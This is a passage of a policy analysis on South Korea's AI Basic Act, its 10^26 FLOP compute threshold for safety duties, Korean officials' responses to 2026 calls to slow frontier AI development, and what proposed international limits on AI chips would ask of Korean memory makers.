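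| Who sees the safety work? | The science minister | The EU's AI Office | The public, for large developers' safety frameworks |
| Incident reports | 24 hours, then 7 and 15 days (draft) | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Duties apply from | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

The European and Korean thresholds differ in legal effect as well as in size. European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to rebut that presumption to avoid the duties. Under the Korean decree, a developer above 10^26 FLOP has duties only if its system also meets the other conditions. A Korean company with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP might have to produce a risk assessment for European regulators but have no duties under Article 32 at home.

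Korea is clearly the strictest only on incident reports, and only if the draft's 24-hour deadline is kept. BSA contrasts that deadline with the EU's 15 days, but the EU figure applies to high-risk AI systems, which are classified by use, and not to general-purpose models above the compute threshold. The comparison with California is fairer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, will allow 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

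The European Union and California both began applying safety requirements to frontier AI before South Korea did. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), which announces a Korean-language guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, says the EU's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, almost six months before Korea's. California's requirements took effect three weeks before Korea's. When the Korean Act took effect, CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) nevertheless called Korea the first jurisdiction to establish safety requirements for high-performance frontier AI, which fits the way the government likes to present the law.

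The claim that Korea was first fails even if a duty counts only once somebody can enforce it. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that European regulators gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when Korea's grace period still had at least five months to run. Korea may well be the first single country to bring such duties into force nationwide through its own law, which is a respectable but much smaller distinction.

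How much we can infer from Korea's threshold also depends on when Korea adopted it relative to similar rules elsewhere. By November 2026, New York had begun registering the companies its law will cover, and Australia had announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations and incident reports. Duties on frontier developers are becoming common in places with very different stakes in the chip industry.

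### What the Act leaves alone

The Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before they train a model, though some proposed treaties would, and it sets no ceiling on compute. A developer that trains a model with 10^28 FLOP has the same duties as one that uses 10^26, even though the larger run would need far more accelerators and therefore more HBM.

The Act's safety rules don't apply to chipmaking. Its duties fall on "AI business operators", which Cooley describes as businesses that develop and provide AI or offer products or services incorporating it. Samsung is an operator when it puts an AI assistant in a phone, but selling memory doesn't make it one, and the Act doesn't require it to ask what its memory customers intend to train.

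In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English contents list (2026), the Act's article on AI data centres is in the third chapter, which covers developing AI technology and fostering the industry. The safety duties are in the fourth. The Act's definition of AI technology includes hardware, so chips most naturally fall under the law as something for the state to support. The three articles that parliament has since added are also in the third chapter. One helps with the cost of using AI products, and the other two concern research institutes.

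The compute threshold might not last in its present form. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of companies, academics and civil-society organisations to look for improvements to the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion and who should bear the duties. If the group decided against compute, Korea would lose the only feature of its law that even loosely resembles a limit on hardware.

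Some lawmakers want to go further than Article 32. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The most ambitious on safety comes from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, who think the present law does too little about high-risk models and cyber threats. Their bill would let the state designate and manage models that gravely threaten national security or public safety. Depending on what "manage" means in practice, this could give the government real power over developers. The bill covers models and the protection of critical infrastructure, and 안's account mentions no limit on AI chips.

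## Who bears the cost of the threshold?

For now, the threshold applies to a few American developers and costs them little. Several of their models have used more than 10^26 FLOP, while a leading Korean model has used about a fiftieth of that. The Korean government is buying GPUs and sponsoring domestic models, so the rule could eventually bind a Korean company, but only after someone in Korea spent trillions of won on computing for a single model.

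### Models above 10^26

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run, when it can find them. Otherwise it infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested this second method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

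Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025 and has 33 entries, none of them Korean. Epoch puts two of them above the Korean threshold, xAI's Grok 3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Others may also exceed it, since Epoch gives no figure for several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later Epoch summary lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the Korean threshold | Estimate by |
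|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 times | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | about 3 × 10^24 | 3% | Scher and colleagues |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | about 2 × 10^24 | 2% | calculation below |

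These models were old by late 2026. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so one more year of growth at that rate would take the largest training run to about 2.5 × 10^27, or 25 times the threshold. Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 are very probably above the threshold.

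The number of models above the threshold is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch counts each new training run once, however many products use the result. The ministry could have a longer list if it decides that the duties apply to every system built on a model.

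The number of systems covered at any one time could stay small even as hundreds pass 10^26 FLOP, because the decree covers only those that are also state-of-the-art. Grok 3 was among the best models in the world in February 2025, but it would be hard to call it state-of-the-art at the end of 2026.

### No names from the ministry

When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government apparently believed that the safety duties applied to nobody. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, which reposts a press report, says the government believes "no current models meet the bar for regulation". But Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicts that the rule will cover a very limited set of advanced models.

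Compute can't explain the count of zero. Grok 3 had been available for eleven months by then, and Epoch classes its estimate of the model's training compute, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as high-precision. Perhaps the ministry thought that no existing system posed a broad and grave enough risk, or perhaps it wouldn't rely on an outsider's estimate.

The ministry does not appear to have named any system since. By then, the duties had been in force for more than ten months, and no system was publicly known to be covered by them. Some companies may have reported to the minister privately.

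### A Korean model at a fiftieth of the line

Anyone can estimate how far a Korean model is from the threshold, because training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token.

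SK Telecom, which belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, has published these figures for its model A.X K1. It has 33 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the Korean threshold and a fifth of the European one. The formula leaves out fine-tuning and other later training, which the ministry's draft notice counts, but those stages would have to use 49 times as much compute as the original run to reach the Korean threshold. To reach 10^26 in a single run, SK Telecom could increase both the model's active parameters and its training data about sevenfold, to some 233 billion parameters and 71 trillion tokens.

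Korea's rule leaves A.X K1 alone, but the training cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would have forbidden it.

### What it would take to cross the line at home

The Korean government wants larger and better models than this. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the official AI plan for 2026 to 2028, lists twelve areas of work, of which the first is building up computing infrastructure and the fourth is acquiring AI models. None of the twelve headings mentions safety.

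The science ministry is running a contest among AI model developers to make Korea less dependent on foreign models. *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes how the state gives selected teams GPUs and training data and cuts the number of teams every six months until 2027. In August 2026 the ministry announced that Epoch had put models from all four teams on its list of notable models. The listing doesn't necessarily mean the models are large, because a model can also qualify by being widely cited or historically significant.

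*과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry's goals for the second half of 2026 included a domestic model at about the level of the world's top ten, backed by 550 trillion won of investment in AI data centres. Ha Jung-woo of the presidential AI council was less sure about the contest, telling Nam in August that the government should review whether the project still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models.

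A cluster of 50,000 GPUs could close the gap in compute within two months. Suppose each GPU achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40% of what an H100 can do in theory:

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

Korea's public purchases began on a smaller scale. The government's April 2025 follow-up plan provided for 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year, at 1.46 trillion won, and a supercomputer with another 8,500 in the first half of 2026. At the same effective speed, the 10,000 GPUs would take 289 days to reach 10^26 operations if they did nothing else. If the government divided them equally among four teams, each team would need more than three years. To reach the threshold within one six-month stage of the contest, a team would need about 16,000 GPUs throughout.

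Supply has since become less of an obstacle. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs over several years, including about 50,000 for the government and similar numbers for Samsung and SK Group. The newest chips are also much faster than the H100, which would shorten all of these times. Korea will probably have enough hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP well before 2030. It is harder to predict whether anyone will devote that much of it to one model, because the state's GPUs also have to serve universities and start-ups, and a team might reach the world's top ten with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was a strong model for its time and was trained with 3% of the threshold amount.

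Money would matter far more to such a developer than the Act would. The April 2025 plan allows 146 million won per GPU, so 50,000 GPUs would cost 7.3 trillion won. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about a fifth of the price of one GPU.

### Objections from Washington and Seoul

CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, commented on the draft decree in late 2025. It called the duties above the threshold "not onerous" and in line with what its industry already did voluntarily. But it objected that a rule based on compute would fall mostly on American companies and leave out their Korean and Chinese competitors. DeepSeek-V3, it said, would be exempt although its abilities were comparable to those of models that Korea would regulate. CCIA thought the rule might breach Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free-trade agreement with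 the United States.

The legal argument looks weak, because the threshold applies to any developer regardless of nationality and California's identical threshold covers much the same companies. But CCIA is surely right about who bears the burden. Its comments are also useful because a lobby has every reason to exaggerate its members' costs, and this one did not. Large American developers already prepare similar safety documents for California and the EU, so most of the extra work in Korea is probably local reporting.

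If Korea insisted on a compute threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply to base models, not to every system built on them, and to be reviewed regularly. It also asked the ministry to put all three conditions in the decree itself and to delay enforcement by six months or, preferably, a year. The decree in force contains the three conditions, and the grace period lasts at least a year.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, goes further in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* and asks parliament to drop compute from Article 32. Its main argument is that compute measures how much computation went into training, which is a poor guide to how people will use the model. A little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's effects, and any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. ITIF would have Korea AISI test released systems in sectors such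 as health care and finance, and publish the results.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the Korean rule, because the decree's extra conditions let the ministry excuse a large but harmless model. The rule can still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, which is a more worrying error than covering a harmless one. ITIF's remedy also has gaps, because a test after release comes too late for a model that can help somebody make a weapon, and Korea AISI can't compel a company to cooperate. Testing and a compute threshold would work better together than alone.

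In Korea, Min attacked the draft from the opposite side. He described a law built to have no effect, in which the ministry first postponed the consequences and then narrowed the scope. He cited the ministry's own documents, according to which the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry could also have used the decree to add new uses to the list of high-impact AI, but it chose not to.

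Min's verdict fits 2026 well, but Epoch's projections cast doubt on his claim that very few models would *ever* meet the threshold. A fixed threshold is weak when the government adopts it and becomes stricter each year it stays in place, at least for models that are still state-of-the-art.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that on 24 December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. Neither the companies that wanted the threshold removed nor the critics who wanted it to have real effect got their way. A month later, in a report reposted by Slashdot, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". That is a fair description of the rule, which makes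 it poor evidence that Korea is unusually willing to accept restraints.

### What troubles Korean companies

The ministry runs a support desk for companies that are unsure what the Act requires. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned transparency, mainly the duty to tell users about AI and label what it produces, and 117 concerned whether a system counts as high-impact. The other 132 covered everything else in the law. Even if all of those had been about the compute threshold, which is very unlikely, transparency would still have drawn more enquiries.

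The typical problems are practical. For example, a company may label AI-generated content with an invisible watermark, but it must then also tell users at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made the content. Some companies say this leaves little point in using an invisible watermark.

Similar questions came up at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications, as 김 reported. Because the bank provides its customers with loans rather than AI, it might argue that it isn't an AI business operator and needn't tell applicants about the software. Kang wanted the law to rule out that reading. She also asked whether insurance pricing and automated investment count as high-impact uses. These questions don't depend on how much compute a company uses, so a bank could face them even with a very small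 model.

### Pressure to tighten the rules

Kim Sung-won's bill of 3 August 2026 is the one most likely to change who bears the cost. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, which could include dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP, Korean ones among them.

Kim's bill was an early-stage proposal from an opposition party. It had been in parliament for four days when 안 counted the nine recent amendment bills on 7 August. Seven of the nine were with the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, and two were still open for public comment. At the end of September the committee was still considering an amendment on labelling.

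According to 안, none of the other bills changes the compute threshold. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party wants companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. A Progressive Party member's bill would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work to employees. Two bills would loosen or divide the labelling duty, and another would make it easier to train AI on data that isn't personal.

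At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, also said that lawmakers should assess the social and economic effects of a new rule before adopting it. The presidential council prefers amending existing laws to writing new ones, so an amendment like Kim's at least takes the form the council favours.

Some of the pressure is about money. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) compares figures from the science ministry's 2027 spending plans, which Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained. The ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The safety and trust budget would buy about 200 GPUs at the price in the April 2025 plan.

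### The price today, and what would raise it

The threshold places almost no burden on Korea at present. The ministry has to pay some officials and respond to some American complaints. No Korean developer is known to be near 10^26 FLOP, and Samsung and SK Hynix can sell as much memory as they could before the Act.

The end of the grace period, in January 2027 at the earliest, would make the duties easier to enforce, but mainly against foreign companies. Even lowering the threshold to the European level wouldn't cover A.X K1. The ministry would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the European level. A Korean company might come under the rule sooner by substantially modifying a very large foreign model, if the final notice keeps that part of the August draft.

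If the threshold comes to burden a South Korean developer, it will most likely be because the government's own programme has succeeded. A sponsored team that trained a state-of-the-art model above 10^26 FLOP would take on the Act's safety duties and answer to the ministry that had helped to pay for the model. Even then the chipmakers would gain, because a cluster of that size needs a great deal of HBM.

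The first real test of how firmly Korea holds to its rule would come if a Korean developer's model crossed the threshold. The government can raise the threshold by decree, and it could reasonably defend doing so, since Epoch warns that any fixed threshold must either rise or cover a rapidly growing number of models. Keeping the threshold and ordering the developer to comply would be stronger evidence of commitment, especially if it somewhat hindered a project that the president wants to succeed.

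## What did Korea say in 2026 when AI leaders called for a slower pace?

Korean ministers and officials said in September and October 2026 that Korea would not slow down and would try to speed up its safety work instead. They were responding to the heads of the leading AI companies, who had endorsed slower development. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Korean attitudes, because the proposal would have required a real sacrifice from anyone building advanced AI. The test is still indirect, because the Korean officials were talking about developing models and hardly mentioned chip factories.

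### The proposal of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, the essay argued that companies should slow down because models were gaining abilities faster than existing safeguards and governance could cope with. Amodei wanted development to continue, but slowly enough for safety research and testing to keep up.

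Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with the general direction.

In July, before the AI leaders' call for a slower pace, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories worried most about AI that automates AI research, because progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

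Two days after Amodei's essay, *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026) described the awkward position this put Korea in. Korea was chasing the United States and China and had no room to slow down, but it also had to be ready in case the ability to test and control AI became a new standard of competition in the market. 정 called the answer "safe acceleration", and the government soon said much the same.

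### Bae's "speed responsibility"

Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and science minister, replied in a social media post on 16 September. Its title was a play on *sokdo jojeol* ("adjusting the speed"), the Korean term for what Amodei proposed. Bae wrote that AI needed *sokdo chaegim* ("speed responsibility") instead.

His main point was that Korea is in no position to slow down its AI now. He argued that a country already ahead can adjust its speed, but that the situation is entirely different for one that is still catching up and has to create new markets. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he expected countries with near-human-level general AI to pull away from the rest in industry, economic strength and security. He also wanted Korean developers to move beyond language models to models that understand what they see and can act on it, for instance in factories.

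Bae used "speed responsibility" to mean that Korea should push ahead boldly with AI in research and industry, and introduce effective technical and legal safeguards more quickly as AI advances faster. According to ZDNet Korea, the problems he had in mind were deepfakes, cybersecurity, privacy and changes to jobs. He also counted wider concerns among the things Korea had to prepare for, including the race to invest and the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI.

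Bae and Amodei therefore agreed that safety should keep pace with capability, but Amodei would slow capability down to achieve this, while Bae would speed up safety work. Bae's approach is much more attractive to a government because, if it works, the country gives up nothing.

Neither account of Bae's post mentions a test that a model would have to pass, or anyone responsible for slowing development if safety falls behind. The closest measure he named was preparing to implement the AI Basic Act, which lets the ministry suspend a dangerous service but not stop a training run. In the same passage he made specific commitments to further development, promising to continue the state-sponsored domestic models and to prepare another programme for frontier models.

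### Brakes at the point of release

Several Korean experts suggested more specifically that limits should apply to the release and use of AI. 김 (2026), in *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*, quotes Park Ji-hwan, who runs the company ThinkforBL. Park compared AI to a car built to exceed 200 kilometres an hour but limited to 80 or 100 on the road. He said researchers should keep improving the technology, while society decides separately how far people may use it. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at the research university KAIST, thought companies would find it hard to slow research while their competitors carried on. He wanted safety checks, with agreed criteria and test data, before a product reaches the public.

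This is a sensible way to deal with unsafe products. It does less to address the danger that worried the July signatories, because a company can automate its AI research without releasing anything. It would also make little difference to chip use. By the time a model reaches a safety check, its developer has already used the chips to train it, and a developer that fails the check may well buy more computing time to try again.

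Shin Jung-kyu, the head of the AI company Lablup, didn't expect anyone to slow down. He told Kim that people who build AI now know it is dangerous, and that this sense of crisis is fairly common among developers and researchers. He predicted that companies would adopt various precautions but that at least one big accident would happen anyway, and he could only hope it would not be fatal.

### The council's seminar

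On 1 October the presidential AI strategy council held a seminar on the calls for a slowdown. The participants broadly agreed that frontier AI needed safeguards. They also thought Korea would lose ground if it slowed down alone while the major powers kept going.

Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI developer Upstage, said AI was moving past superintelligence towards systems that evolve by themselves, according to iNews24. He argued that a slowdown in Korea might make its gap with the big foreign companies permanent and leave it more dependent on them. He said Korea should first acquire self-evolving technology, and then consider adjusting its pace, including safeguards, in line with the global trend.

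Kim left room for joining others, which makes his position more open than a flat refusal. But he would have Korea consider a slower pace only after building AI that improves itself, which is very close to what the July signatories wanted the option of slowing. If every country that was behind did the same, each would reach the dangerous stage before it agreed to discuss the danger. Kim also has a commercial interest, as the head of a company that builds models.

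Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the existing law can't adequately manage the risks of frontier models through either of its main categories, high-impact AI and advanced AI defined by compute. He said the models are becoming more general and less predictable too quickly. His criticism seems reasonable, since people can use a general-purpose agent in ways that no list includes, and a model below the compute threshold may have abilities that its developer didn't expect.

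It is unclear what Choi's criticism implies for limits on chips. Someone who considers compute a poor guide to danger will probably not favor a cap on chip output, which is blunter than any compute threshold. But if nobody can predict which models will be dangerous, a limit on the total supply of computing power has the advantage of not depending on such predictions. Choi himself asked only that the country examine technical and institutional responses.

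Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice chair, gave the official position. He accepted that the risks had grown, but said Korea needed safe frontier AI to be one of the top three AI powers and an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain. ETNews reported in its headline that the council had ruled out any slowdown, and described a plan to build Korea's own models while speeding up verification and control even more.

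Ha also said that Korea should be able to speak up on safety and regulation, and that to do so it must be able to build good AI and have the power to influence others. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence similarly argued that Korea needed its own ability to evaluate and control models, but Lee also wanted international cooperation.

This argument has some merit. The countries that write the rules for a technology are usually the ones that have it, and a state with no models of its own has little to offer in exchange for other countries' restraint. But once a country has spent heavily to gain a say in the rules, it has more to lose from a limit. Ha also told the same seminar, ZDNet Korea reported, that Korea had already risen to about third in the world in frontier AI capability. If he was right, Korea already had much of the standing he thought it needed and could have begun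 to use it.

### Refusing to go alone

A government's refusal to slow down on its own is almost no evidence of whether it would join a common limit, because most governments willing to join one would still refuse to act alone.

Much of what Koreans said that autumn was a refusal of this kind. The seminar's participants objected to Korea slowing down *by itself*. ZDNet Korea quotes Bae's post as distinguishing the leaders from a catching-up country that lowers its speed *seuseuro* ("by itself" or "of its own accord"). iNews24 quotes the same sentence without that word. The longer version leaves a little more room for a slowdown that everyone shares, though one adverb is weak evidence.

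The United States, the government that mattered most, was not offering a common limit either. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A Korean minister who publicly offered to join a common limit would have annoyed Korea's main ally and gained nothing.

But Bae's argument about catching up would still apply even if other countries joined in. If a leading foreign developer uses 50 times as much training compute as a Korean one, and both stop increasing it on the same day, the foreign developer keeps that 50-fold lead for as long as the agreement lasts. A government that fears being left behind therefore has a reason to reject the agreement, however many countries sign it.

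If governments agreed, by contrast, on a fixed training cap of 10^26 FLOP, the leaders would have to hold their training compute steady or reduce it, while SK Telecom, whose A.X K1 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, could still increase its own fiftyfold. Bae's reasoning would support such an agreement until Korean developers reached the cap. The much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose would not allow them any such increase.

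An output cap is probably the worst of these for a country in Korea's position, even without counting any lost sales. It leaves existing accelerators with their current owners and makes new ones scarcer for everyone who still needs them. The 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia plans to supply to Korea over several years equal only about 1.3% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. An agreement could reserve part of the remaining production for countries that are behind, and Korea would have a strong case for requesting this. Without such a clause, Bae's argument against slowing down applies almost as well to a common output cap as to a pause by one country.

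A government willing to slow down could also have said that Korea would do so if the leaders did. This would have committed it to very little, since the leaders were unlikely to slow down. Neither Bae in his post nor Ha in his speech is reported to have made this offer. Kim Sung-hoon came closest, but he does not speak for the state.

So the autumn's statements should lower the estimate of Korea's willingness, but only a little. The invented example still had 79 willing and 432 unwilling governments, which put the chance of willingness at about 15.5%. If 70% of the willing governments and 95% of the unwilling ones would have answered Amodei as Bae did, about 55 willing and 410 unwilling governments remain, and the chance falls to about 12%.

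### The decisions of 6 November

The council took up safety again at its plenary meeting on 6 November, its first since settling the national AI plan in February. Its immediate problem was the number of bills that mentioned AI. 김 reported that members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous Assembly. The council adopted a framework for ministries to follow when they write or amend laws on AI.

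For companies, the framework puts clarifying existing standards ahead of adding new duties. But if a risk from AI misuse to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights becomes real, and existing law can't easily deal with it, the government will seek new legislation quickly. The council also left open a separate law to support fields such as AI data centres, where speed would help Korean industry compete.

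Ha told the meeting that companies should be able to predict the rules and citizens should be able to feel safe, according to ETNews. This approach is reasonable for ordinary regulation but fits badly with any kind of cap, because the exception for safety applies only once a danger has become real. The case for capping chips or training runs is that governments should act before then, while they still can.

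The same meeting set up seven task forces, including one to prepare a national response to superintelligence. That task force reports directly to Ha and has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the AI plan. The plan's twelve headings don't mention safety, so ten serious proposals on superintelligence could change its priorities, but the additions could also be more ways to build AI faster. Judging by Ha's remarks in October, they will probably combine more testing with more domestic capability. The task force is still the most obvious place for a Korean official to raise international limits, if any official wants to.

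Another of the seven will promote a Korean "full stack", meaning domestic AI models running on domestic AI processors. It is supposed to test at least ten combinations of models and processors and deploy the resulting services in at least five places. At the same meeting, then, the government was preparing for superintelligence and trying to expand the market for Korean AI chips, and it gave no sign that it saw any tension between the two.

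### What the president has said

Lee Jae Myung has spoken more gravely about AI than his ministers, though mainly in 2025. On 24 September that year, he chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and said that if AI led to human extinction, the reason would probably be a failure to create "universal norms for humanity" that matched the scale of the change. In the translation in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, he also warns of an AI-driven arms race, and of a surge in terrorism and cyberattacks if people lose control of the technology.

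That is about as close as any Korean leader has come to accepting the premise behind an international limit. Lee's view that missing rules could contribute to extinction gives him a reason to want strong ones. But he also said that reversing technological progress was "neither possible nor realistic", and compared the attempt to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. He advised competing for national interests and cooperating for the benefit of all.

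An output cap would slow the growth in the number of chips but leave every existing model and machine in place, so it wouldn't reverse anything. Lee's words therefore don't strictly rule one out, but he associates resistance to technology with machine-breaking and would need some persuading.

In 2026 Lee talked mostly about sharing AI. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, according to iNews24, he said that many developing countries lacked proper access to AI's opportunities and that every country should share in its results. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, he warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub in Korea to work on problems such as climate change, health and food. The other leaders in Xinhua's account of the meeting mostly discussed control and safeguards.

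These are respectable aims, and a government can hold them and still fear losing control. But they are in tension with a limit on chips, because bringing AI to more people in more countries takes more computing power, unless those who already have a lot of it give some up.

### The Manchester Compact, and silence on chips

Britain has since given Korea another chance to state its position. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

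No Korean response had appeared in English-language news by early December. This means very little, because the proposal was so recent and officials may have commented in Korean. As a G20 member, Korea will have to answer eventually. It could probably accept most of the compact easily, because the AI Basic Act already requires risk assessments and incident reports for the largest systems, and Korea AISI would welcome more work as an independent evaluator. Signing would therefore be weak evidence of openness to chip limits, for the same reason that co-hosting the Seoul summit was. A Korean demand that the independent checks include a power to halt training would be much stronger evidence, although the compact's four subjects do not include chip production.

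None of these statements contains an official Korean position on output caps. Lee, Bae, Ha and the council neither accept nor reject a limit on how many AI chips or memory stacks factories may make. Their silence isn't a refusal, since the autumn's argument was about how fast to develop AI, and trade or industry officials may have views that a debate about models would not bring out. Lee came closest to the subject in San Francisco in July, when he presented Korea's planned chip factories as an investment "to prevent global semiconductor shortages" (Ji, 2026, *Lee’s San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub for building*), whereas an output cap is meant to create a shortage.

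## What would proposed limits on AI chips ask of Korean factories?

Most published proposals would have Samsung and SK Hynix keep records and perhaps admit inspectors, but would let them make as much memory as they can sell. Only a few would limit the companies' output. All the proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and no government has adopted one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty doesn't exist yet.

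Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. The measures that would cost a manufacturer the most appear in the fewest of them. The table shows their count of the proposals that include each measure, and what the measure would probably mean for a Korean memory plant.

| Measure | Likely demand on a memory plant | Proposals with it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of where AI chips are | Little, since the duty falls mainly on sellers and owners of finished chips | 7 |
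| Tracking of chip production | Record each batch of HBM from the factory to the buyer | 6 |
| Factory inspections | Admit inspectors and cameras, and open stock records | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | Refuse some customers | 3 |
| Caps on chip production | Make no more than a set amount | 2 |

### From registries to inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would track the most advanced chips in a registry and export them only to countries with adequate AI rules. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from six companies, all of them American except TSMC, so it would require little of Korea at first. But South Korea is one of five producer countries whose cooperation the plan would need.

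Later, Belfield would add random audits of suppliers and a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If a batch went missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would extend such records to components, so SK Hynix would have to document its HBM until the packaging company signed for it. That is a modest request, since customers presumably want to know which batch a stack came from anyway. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, report that faulty HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures.

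Under an earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), governments would declare both their AI chips and the machines that make them.

Inspections are more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart describe combining human inspectors, cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. The inspectors would check that a plant had the capacity its owner claimed and was not making or shipping anything without permission. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and estimate it would take less than a year to prepare. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could examine samples of chips midway through production to check for security features required by an agreement. In a memory plant, samples could also confirm which product a line was making.

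### The 2025 draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would make monitoring compulsory. Under Article VI of their draft, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip factories and key inputs, and would track each new chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. The article lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor, along with processor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. A future annex would set out the methods.

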